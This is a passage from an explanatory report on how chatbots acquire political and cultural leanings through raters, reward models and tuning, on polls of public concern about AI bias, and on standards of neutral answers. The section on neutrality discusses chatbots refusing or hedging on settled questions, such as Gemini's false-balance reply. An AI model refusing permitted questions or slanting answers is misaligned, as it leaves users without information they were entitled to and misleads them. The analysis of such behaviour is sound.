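The published figures describe a narrow group of raters. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters had varied backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American". Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that several data-work companies manage the raters who choose between answers, but this doesn't reveal who those raters are.

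These raters resemble the well-educated Americans whose views OpenAI's tuned models matched best in OpinionQA. This suggests that raters' opinions may influence the models, but raters who follow written rules aren't simply expressing their own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead had 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the answers they personally preferred.

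Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about the death penalty. Answer A sets out both sides, answer B argues for abolition, and 60 raters prefer A. The reward model turns these choices into a score for each answer, r(A) and r(B).

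Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way to do it, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A is the logistic function of the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing. For a 60% preference, the formula run backwards gives:

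r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The developer trains the reward model on many thousands of comparisons, adjusting its scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

### How tuning enlarges a majority

Tuning a chatbot towards high scores can push it into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this step. The penalty weight, β, sets how much such movement costs. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, which for two answers comes to:

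odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the penalty weight is 0.2 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, so the odds were 1 to 1. Dividing the gap by the weight gives 0.405 / 0.2 = 2.03, and e^2.03 is about 7.6. The odds of A are now 7.6 to 1, so the model gives A with probability 7.6 / 8.6, or 88%, compared with the 60% of raters who preferred it.

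The size of the jump comes from the penalty weight. The raters' odds were 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and dividing the gap by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying 1.5 by itself five times over (1.5⁵ = 7.6). A weaker penalty enlarges the majority further. The starting point matters too, as the same formula shows for other cases in which 60% of raters prefer A:

| Chance of A before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
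|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model reproduces the raters' split only when the penalty weight is 1 and the starting odds are even. With no penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 would be enough to make the model give the winning answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". It is a plausible reason why one of OpenAI's tuned models assigned so little probability to minority answers in OpinionQA.

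In real training, unlike in the example, a chatbot chooses among countless possible answers and rarely starts with even odds between two of them. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, the starting probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the answers differed in length. With a penalty weight of 0.2, a model that starts with a 1% chance of giving A would end at only 7%, even though most raters preferred A. In such cases, the tuned model's answers reflect the earlier model's leaning more than the raters' preferences.

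The formula also assumes that the developer tunes the model all the way to the best trade-off, but developers often stop early, which limits the amplification. The reward model's estimate of the gap may also be wrong, and raters choose answers for their length, tone and accuracy as well as their values. Finally, the formula gives the same result for 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B as it does for 100 people who each choose A 60% of the time, so it doesn't distinguish a divided public from an undecided one.

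Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. This reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% in one test model and 41% in the other. Amplification therefore results from how developers set up the tuning, and they could reduce it.

### What the reward model brings with it

A reward model learns from raters' judgments, but developers usually build it from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, one built from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the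 Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between words about relationships and words about achievement across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. They then trained their own reward models from both starting models on identical data. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third starting model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that. One-word answers are a narrow test, but because the training data was identical, the difference clearly came from the starting models.

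If facts tend to favour one political side, even raters who cared only about accuracy would give a model a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts, including school science and Wikipedia entries, and removed the few political items. They trained on each collection with three sizes of pretrained model, for 12 combinations. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, which GPT-3.5 had written to match in topic, style and length.

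In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple word patterns, such as more negations in both false and right-leaning statements, could explain this. The patterns seemed to explain the lean for one of the four collections, but the rest of it remains unexplained.

The lean varied by topic in a way that facts alone don't readily explain. It was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and much weaker on climate change, where the science is clearest. On taxes and the death penalty, the fact-trained models gave higher scores to right-leaning statements.

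Ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, also scored left-leaning statements higher in this test. Yet *Reward Model Perspectives* found that seven such models best matched the poll answers of people from the American South with less formal education. Both studies tested two of the same models, so differences between the tests probably explain part of the contradiction. In the poll comparison, reward scores that are close together become a nearly even split between the answer options, which makes a model appear to match any group whose answers are evenly split.

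### Which stage matters most

The newest studies disagree about where values enter. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pretrained models with the chat versions the same companies made from them. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the countries' roles, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

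Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven had moved towards their developer's side. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 for China. Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese, so Chinese text alone evidently didn't make the model favour China on this test.

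The general pattern is less certain than the Qwen result. Six out of seven could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Pretrained models may also have leanings that a forced choice between A and B doesn't reveal. The evidence doesn't fully support the study's title, because the comparison can't separate the effect of human judgement in post-training from the effect of the data used.

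Post-training seems to change the direction of a model's lean less on domestic politics. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had models role-play 20 situations, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had other models score the replies from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). A pretrained Qwen model scored 25.7 and its tuned version 26.1. Both leans are modest, since a deliberately balanced text scored 15.5. Ceron and colleagues also found that the pretrained OLMo 3 leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly and less consistently.

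It would fit these results if models learn associations in pretraining, and post-training determines which of them a model expresses by default and how firmly. A pretrained model hardly has a default answer about the death penalty, for example, until it is trained on sample replies and ratings. Post-training can produce a position that pretraining didn't if the developer's data includes specific answers on a topic, as Alibaba's may on China. Otherwise, it mostly strengthens or weakens an existing lean. However, all these models are small, and the leading companies do far more post-training on theirs.

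Some researchers also worry that safety tuning, which teaches models to refuse or soften sensitive answers, suppresses what they learned about other cultures. Tuning is unlikely to erase most of this knowledge, because recent tuned models can place named countries quite accurately on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The knowledge may still be missing from their default answers, or they may refuse to give it, as AceGPT did when asked about national pride. To detect subtler losses, researchers would have to ask one model the same cultural questions just before and just after its safety tuning.

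### Choice, side effect or fact

Developers' deliberate choices explain some differences between models. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt in which xAI allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Grok was the only one of their eight models without a clear liberal lean. Its scores averaged −7.8 but varied too widely to distinguish that average from zero.

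Most models lean left, but their developers probably didn't choose this. If they had, rival companies whose owners have very different politics would all have made the same choice. Even Gab would have had to make it, because its model Arya often leans left although the company advertises it as conservative.

Unintended effects of the training data and the raters explain the models' shared lean better than deliberate design does. Developers use similar web text, hire similar raters and sometimes train on replies from one another's models. Tuning can also turn a small majority for one view into a large one. Nobody has measured the size of each effect in a leading chatbot, which is a weakness of this explanation.

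The correlation between facts and political positions probably contributes to chatbots' political lean on some subjects, but it can't explain all of it. Chatbots tend to argue against the death penalty, whereas the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts preferred the right-leaning statements about it, so the chatbots' lean on that subject probably has another source.

Each explanation for the lean predicts something different. If developers choose it, it should change when they rewrite their guidelines but keep the same data and raters. If it is a side effect, it should shrink when they balance the political documents in the data, or when different raters apply the same guidelines. If it comes from training models to be factually accurate, a reward model trained to prefer false statements should lean the other way, and chatbots should show the lean on factual questions,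 such as whether executions deter murder, but not on moral ones, such as whether murderers deserve to die. Researchers can run most of these tests on small open models, but only the companies have the data and checkpoints for the chatbots people use.

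## How many people worry about biased values, and who they are

Most chatbots' answers favor some cultural and political values over others, and developers probably didn't choose much of this bias. How hard developers should work to remove it depends partly on how many people mind. Estimates range from more than half of the American public to a share so small that pollsters seem not to have measured it. They differ mostly because researchers ask about it in different ways.

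The number of people who say they mind biased values in a chatbot, such as when it argues against the death penalty, depends on how they are asked. Researchers can ask how concerned people are about bias in AI, and someone who has never thought about it can answer "very". They can also have people rate bias alongside a long list of other worries, ask what people want from AI in their own words and count the replies that mention bias, or find out how many have changed chatbots because of it. Each method demands more of the respondent than the one before, so the counts should fall, and on the whole they do.

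### When a pollster names the worry

In August 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults how concerned they were about several possible problems with AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions, 56% about AI eliminating jobs, and 66% about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

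"Bias in decisions" covers much more than a chatbot's values. The phrase suggests a program that turns down a job applicant or misjudges a patient because of race or sex, and the Pew researchers discuss the result mainly in those terms. Someone who worries about hiring software may have no opinion on how ChatGPT answers a question about the death penalty. Most respondents also had little experience with chatbots, and only a third had ever used one.

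Pew asked the same questions of 1,013 people in the United States who had spoken or published at AI conferences, nearly all of whom had used chatbots. Of these experts, 55% were highly concerned about bias, the same share as in the general public, so inexperience doesn't explain the public's concern. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. Women among the experts were far more worried about bias than men, while the gap between men and women in the general public was small. The experts' figures describe only the people who replied, not the whole field.

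In a June 2026 poll, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 American voters how much they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to The Center Square's *Poll*, 57% were distrustful, with 29% answering "not very much" and 28% "not at all". But the question covers both accuracy and bias, so a voter who thinks chatbots invent facts gives the same answer as one who finds them accurate but left-wing. Pew found that more people worry about inaccuracy than about bias, so many of the 57% may have had inaccuracy in mind.

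Distrust was more common among voters over 65 (64%) than among those under 30 (54%). Trust was more common among people with a college degree (40%) than among those without one (34%), and in households earning over $100,000 (42%) than in those earning under $50,000 (32%). The Center Square describes the people counted as trusting AI as trusting it "a great deal", but these percentages must also include people who gave a milder answer, because only 43% of all voters did not express distrust.

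Well-educated and well-off Americans are also the people whose opinions OpenAI's early tuned models matched best. They may trust chatbots more because the answers sound reasonable to them. The pollster, Mike Noble, has the simpler explanation that people trust a technology more when they are used to it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a March 2026 Verasight survey, 63% of American adults said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote in the midterm elections, and 38% were not at all comfortable. Answers again differed by age, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable with the idea, compared with 22% of those 65 and over. Many of those who were uncomfortable may suspect that chatbots are biased, but some may think voters should make up their own minds even if the chatbot is fair.

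### Whose views people think designers consider

Pew also asked how well the people who design AI programs take the experiences and views of six groups into account. The table gives the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well".

| Group | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 75% |
| Women | 27% | 44% |
| White adults | 40% | 73% |
| Asian adults | 25% | 50% |
| Black adults | 19% | 27% |
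| Hispanic adults | 17% | 25% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, with men and White adults well ahead. The public's figures are lower partly because around four in ten adults, or more, said they weren't sure. Only 19% thought designers consider Black adults' views well, but because so many were unsure, at most about 40% thought designers do this badly. The equivalent maximum for White adults' views is about 20%.

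Women were less likely than men to think that AI designers consider women well. Among the public, 22% of women and 33% of men thought so, compared with 27% of women and 50% of men among the experts. Differences between racial groups were mostly modest, so Black and Hispanic Americans aren't the only ones who think that designers overlook them. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their opinions separately, which its researchers attributed to the make-up of the field.

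These answers are about race and sex. Pew chose the groups because they feature in well-known cases of AI bias and because space in the survey was limited. The results therefore can't show how many conservatives, Muslims or Texans feel that designers overlook them, even though much of the argument about chatbots concerns political and religious values.

People can also worry about bias without having seen a biased answer, because they distrust the companies. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 29% agreed that generative AI systems, which include chatbots, "are designed to operate with the public's best interest", 42% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed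 and used. That finding is more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

### Where bias ranks among other worries

A person who is very concerned about bias may be just as concerned about all the other AI risks in a survey. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, tested this in October 2025 with a survey described in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* The survey asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 worries, shown in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

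People worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Ideological bias ranked eighth, and bias and discrimination ranked tenth. The top three worries were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but scores in the middle were so close that a different sample of 403 people might have ranked ideological bias as high as fifth or as low as eleventh. Every worry except the possible suffering of AI systems averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", so moderate concern about ideological bias was close to what people reported for nearly every worry.

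This study asked about two kinds of bias separately. The item on discrimination describes unfair treatment of groups and gives the example of software that predicts reoffending from skewed arrest records. The item on ideological bias covers, in Clearer Thinking's wording, "favoritism toward progressive or conservative viewpoints". More conservative participants were slightly less worried about discrimination, with a correlation of −0.16, so political outlook accounted for under 3% of the variation in answers. For ideological bias, Travis M. reports no correlation with conservatism that was both statistically significant and stronger than 0.15.

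This is surprising, because the description of ideological bias used an example that had angered many conservatives. Google's image generator had drawn some of America's founders as Black and some German soldiers of the Second World War as Asian women. People on both sides may be about equally worried about the same thing, or they may worry about opposite things. A progressive who fears that Elon Musk will push Grok to the right and a conservative who finds ChatGPT too liberal would both give this item a high rating, so their ratings would show no correlation with their politics. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask which way people think chatbots lean.

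The participants were also more worried about society than about themselves. At the start of the study, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves than about society. Someone could therefore sincerely worry about how chatbots affect other voters and still use one every day.

### What people bring up themselves

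Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied open-ended replies from people who weren't given a list of worries. The replies came from PRISM, a collection of survey answers and chatbot conversations from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, including samples matched to the populations of Britain and the United States. Respondents had to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and describe in two to five sentences the traits they wanted and the behaviour they didn't. Replies averaged 40 words.

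One researcher read every reply and marked which of about 50 values each person asked for or rejected. The most requested value was truthfulness, which 729 people (49%) asked for. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. People most often rejected the trait "influential", which 265 (18%) said they didn't want and 12 said they did.

That 18% is the closest thing to a count of people who raise biased values unasked, but it combines people who wanted a model to leave decisions to the user with people who wanted it to be neutral or unbiased. It includes people who simply dislike being told what to do, so the share who had bias in mind is lower. But some people who asked for facts added that they wanted no bias or "politicisation", and another 12% asked for fairness or no discrimination. It is unclear how many of these people were thinking of a chatbot's opinions.

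The coding itself adds uncertainty. A second researcher independently marked a tenth of the replies, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.49 across the codes. To see what that means for a figure of 18%, suppose two coders each apply a code to 18 replies in 100. By chance alone they would agree on about 70 of the 100:

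0.18² + 0.82² = 0.70

A kappa of 0.49 means that the two coders' agreement is about halfway between the 70 replies in 100 expected by chance and all 100, so they agree on 85 and disagree on 15. Both apply the code to only 10 or 11 replies, and at least one applies it to 25 or 26. Depending on how strictly a coder reads, the same replies could therefore give a figure from 10% to 26%. Agreement on this code may have been better or worse than average.

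People who complained about a specific bias disagreed about its direction. One objected to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint. Satisfying that person would probably displease two others, one who thought the training data came too much from the West and another who objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for differences between groups. People with a graduate degree were 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and 7 points more likely to ask for several viewpoints. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers also compared how often groups rejected influence and bias, but highlight no group that stood out. They had no data on people's politics, so the study can't show whether the left or the right complains more. They call the analysis exploratory, since testing this many combinations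 will turn up some differences by chance.

In a much larger study in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* lists the most common concerns as unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The news site DIGIT adds the next two, loss of thinking skills (16.3%) and governance (14.7%), and mentions bias and discrimination only among the concerns outside these five. So presumably fewer than 15% raised bias or discrimination, even though participants named 2.3 concerns on average.

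People who object to Claude's values may have stopped using Claude before the interview, or may not have cared to tell it about their objections. Still, when nobody suggested a worry to them, two very different groups both talked about whether AI gets things right much more often than about whose side it takes.

People who don't mention biased values may still care about them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people answering in a few sentences mention what bothers them and leave out what they take for granted. Someone who believes chatbots are fair has no reason to ask for fairness, but might be furious to learn that they aren't.

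### Republicans and Democrats

Recent polls mostly show small differences between Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI. Where there is a gap, Republicans are more favourable, although conservative politicians complain most loudly about biased chatbots.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% | 87% | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 |
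| Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% | 67% | Verasight, March 2026 |
| Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% | 28% | The Center Square, June 2026 |

The June poll included about 1,000 people from each party, so its 5-point gap is only just larger than chance would often produce. The gap in the March poll was smaller, at 4 points. Anthropic likewise found that Americans didn't divide heavily by party on most questions about AI.

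This seems to conflict with the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Republican readers saw a stronger left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats did. But those readers were comparing pairs of political answers and looking for slant. A Republican who uses ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets may never see an answer that annoys him, and so may say he trusts it.

In a poll published by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year. Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may be reassuring his voters. The poll also found that 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, so the gap in enthusiasm may have more to do with work than with values.

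In August 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Democrats could likewise become the party more worried about biased chatbots if people came to believe that the government was pushing companies to the right. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* reports that some Democrats already fear AI will start to tilt rightwards because of Trump's order calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

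### Outside the United States

Worry about bias doesn't follow the measured distance between models' values and countries' values. If it did, it would be strongest in places such as Jordan, Libya and Ghana, whose survey answers were furthest from GPT-4o's, and weakest in northern and western Europe. Britain is among the countries whose values early models matched best, yet *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) found that 38% of Britons trust AI not to discriminate or show bias, and describes them as less confident than people in many other countries.

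People in poorer countries generally trust AI more. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more than those in advanced economies, feel more positive about it and have more confidence that industry will use it in the public interest. These differences remain after accounting for age and education. People in emerging economies may not have noticed the mismatch in values, or they may consider it minor compared with the benefit of a free tutor or translator. General trust in AI is at best a rough guide to what people think of a model's opinions, so a survey would need to ask about those opinions directly.

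Indonesia is one of the few such countries with a survey that mentions bias in language technology. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports 811 valid replies, collected in late 2024 from speakers of 70 of the country's more than 700 local languages. The survey asked whether people had heard of bias and gave two examples: a computer that assumes doctors are men and one that reflects prejudice against a religion or political group. Of the 654 people who had heard of it, 38.8% expressed concern about AI, compared with 26.1% of the 157 who hadn't. Overall, 36.3% were concerned and 92.6% were excited.

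Indonesians were asked how they felt about developing language technology for their own regional language. A third expressed worry, but the question didn't mention bias, and the most worried answer on offer was "a little worried". The figure therefore covers mild worry about anything from privacy to bad translations, not only bias.

The researchers counted respondents as aware even if they said they didn't know much about bias. By the paper's stricter count, 448 of the 811 were aware. They recruited respondents through professional networks that included teachers, universities and journalists, and more than 80% had been to university, so the general public has probably heard less about bias. The link between awareness and concern is plausible, but people who follow technology news might score higher on both without one causing the other.

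In the Clearer Thinking study of Americans, people who said they knew a lot about AI were no more concerned overall than people who said they knew little. This is evidence against the simple idea that worry about bias will grow as chatbots and news about them make people more aware of AI. But the sample included almost nobody who knew nothing about AI.

### The organised critics

The best-known recent complaint from the American right is an April 2026 study of leading chatbots by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. According to *AI Systems Show Ideological Bias, Lean Center-Left, New Report Finds* (Political Bytes, 2026), the institute found a similar centre-left lean across the industry and called for more transparency from developers. Fox News covered the study in *The AI you use every day is biased* (Macias, 2026),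 which blames hidden design choices for how chatbots respond and, ultimately, for how their users think.

Most tests on American political questions support the claim about models' political lean, though the lean is probably more a side effect of training than a hidden choice. The demand for transparency makes sense either way, because outsiders could find out how much of the lean was deliberate if companies published more about their data and their instructions to raters.

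Critics who speak for under-represented groups are less of a movement, and many are researchers. They usually complain about who takes part. A Hispanic expert told Pew that there were no African Americans in the expert's department. A Black expert asked an image generator for a Black family around a table and got a series of pictures in which everyone looked biracial. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a handful of companies now define truth and good behaviour for the whole world, and that regulators and a wider public should have a say.

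For some groups, the first problem is that models barely work in their language. About 4 million people speak Bugis, an Indonesian language, and Al Kautsar and colleagues report that less than 10 megabytes of training data exists for it. Bugis speakers were among the most eager in the survey to have this technology. People who can't get a usable reply in their own language have little occasion to object to a model's values, so surveys of worried users will miss them.

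The two camps want different remedies. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT sounds like a university campus won't be satisfied if OpenAI hires a more varied group of graduates, and a Bugis speaker gains nothing from a model that gives equal space to Republicans and Democrats. Each camp's activity is weak evidence of how many users share its concern, because a think tank can reach a national audience and influence a president whether its complaint bothers 5% of users or 50%.

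### Whether worried people do anything about it

If many people cared a lot about a chatbot's politics, some would switch to another. Conservatives have been able to switch to Arya, Gab's chatbot. Arya is prominent enough that Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* mentions it alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, but there seem to be no reliable public figures for how many people use it.

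Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but only 8% of American adults use it. Many of them presumably use it because it is built into the social network X or because they like its other features, so the share of Americans who picked a chatbot for its right-wing politics is probably well below 8%. Users on the left may have avoided Grok because of its politics, but usage figures can't show how many.

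ChatGPT also kept its lead even though its model was the most one-sided in the Washington Post's test. Users may stay out of habit or care more about things like price and whether the code runs. They may also not notice the bias. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, only about half of the people who talked to a deliberately biased model recognised the bias. Even plain facts are hard to check. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, only 20% of American adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

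Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 conversations from PRISM, in which people chose between models' answers. Twelve of the models' responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Nearly half of the people in PRISM's survey had asked for truthfulness, but some evidently couldn't recognise it. A slant that comes from emphasis rather than false statements must be even harder to spot.

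One user in the same conversations made the opposite mistake, taking correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines for propaganda. A complaint about bias is good evidence that someone is unhappy with an answer, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

The people most exposed to chatbots' political answers aren't always the ones who worry most about them. caucusai found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to ask chatbots about the 2026 election. Young voters were also the least distrustful of AI in The Center Square's poll. Older voters distrusted it most, but they tend not to ask chatbots about politics. Voters of colour include Black and Hispanic Americans, whose views Pew's respondents thought AI designers considered least.

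None of this shows that people would choose a slanted chatbot if they could see the slant. In surveys, partisans rate unslanted answers above ones that favour their own side. The missing test would give people free access to two chatbots that differ only in slant and record which one they keep using over several months.

### Why the figures can't be added together

If Pew's 55% and The Center Square's 57% had come from the same people at the same time, anywhere from 12% (55 + 57 − 100) to 55% would be in both groups. The exact overlap is unknown because no one asked the same respondents both questions. The same goes for the 18% in PRISM and the 63% who don't want a chatbot's help with their vote.

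The polls also measure different things in different populations. One concerns biased decisions, another untrustworthy news, and another unwanted influence. Some cover all adults in one country, and others cover online workers or one company's customers. Pew did its fieldwork in 2024, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Because of these differences, an average of the polls' figures would be meaningless.

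Estimates of how many people worry about bias are rough and depend on the kind of question. When pollsters ask specifically about bias in AI, a little over half of Americans say they are highly concerned. When people describe their concerns in their own words, somewhere between one in ten and one in five object to bias or to being influenced, and the share who mean a chatbot's political or cultural values must be smaller. The share who have changed chatbots over it is unknown and probably small. Someone could therefore cite a poll to claim that most people worry about biased AI, or to claim that users mainly want it to be accurate.

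Neither number measures how strongly people feel. The one in ten who raise the subject unprompted may care about it more than the rest of the 55% put together. How a developer should weigh a few strong objections against many mild ones is a separate problem. A better survey would begin with an open question to a representative sample of chatbot users, before any mention of bias. Later questions would cover which way users think their chatbot leans, whether they mind, and whether they have ever stopped using a chatbot because of its lean.

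## What a neutral answer would be

People who complain about a chatbot's values often want it changed in opposite ways, so its developer needs a standard for a fair answer. Researchers have proposed several standards, and these give very different results for questions of value and questions of fact.

The question of value can again be about the death penalty. For the question of fact, suppose a user asks whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. He was born in Hawaii, but some Americans claimed for years that he was born in Kenya.

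### Six standards and two questions

| Standard | Should we keep the death penalty? | Was Obama born in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No answer | No answer, although the fact is settled |
| Give both sides equal room | One paragraph for each side | One paragraph for a false claim |
| Cover every reasonable view | Every position that people reasonably hold | Yes, unless the doubters' view counts as reasonable |
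| Match public opinion | Each side's case, as often as the public holds it | A false answer for some users |
| Follow the evidence | Facts about costs and wrongful convictions, but no verdict | Yes |
| Win equal approval from both sides | The answer that both sides like about equally and as much as possible | Possibly a hedge, if the doubters are one of the sides |

Refusing to answer is easy to understand and avoids openly taking a side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusals also frustrate users and can harm them, for example if a model won't tell members of a minority what their rights are. A model that refuses only one side's questions is biased overall, even though no single refusal states an opinion.

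*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined two of the other standards. Under "Overton pluralism", a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question at once. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. Under "distributional pluralism", a model's answers over many replies match the spread of opinion in a population.

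Matching public opinion is useful for simulating a poll but works badly for informing people. If 10% of the public doubted that Obama was born in the United States, a model that matched public opinion would give a false answer to 10 of every 100 users who asked where he was born.

Whether an answer covers every reasonable view depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition includes both answers supported by inconclusive evidence and answers that large parts of the population would agree with, so a false belief could qualify if enough people held it.

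Following the evidence settles the question about Obama, but on the death penalty it can only inform people's judgement.

### False balance

Giving both sides equal room is misleading when one side is plainly wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or a consensus for one of them. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Obama was born in Hawaii but said it was fine for others to keep questioning it. Journalists often fall into false balance because they want to be fair or to prove that they are. A false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it.

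Chatbots can make the mistake of staying neutral when the evidence clearly supports one answer. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed this answer. Andrew Hall uses the case in Free Systems to argue that models should set out the trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that telling these cases apart is enormously difficult, and asks developers to publish how they do it.

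Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions. They considered the subject settled and thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 69% of its replies and avoided the question in another 17%. Both models are old, and the researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves. A government that rejects one of these rights would presumably prefer less direct answers.

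Rules against one-sidedness can also discourage people from discussing a subject at all. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said stations avoided such issues so they wouldn't have to give airtime to every side. A developer under pressure to make its chatbot balanced might likewise find it easiest to have the chatbot refuse to discuss them.

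### Counting the views that an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned Overton pluralism into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans and chose 60 questions, of which 15 were political and the rest concerned subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant wrote down their own view on three questions and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's ratings average at least 4:

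coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

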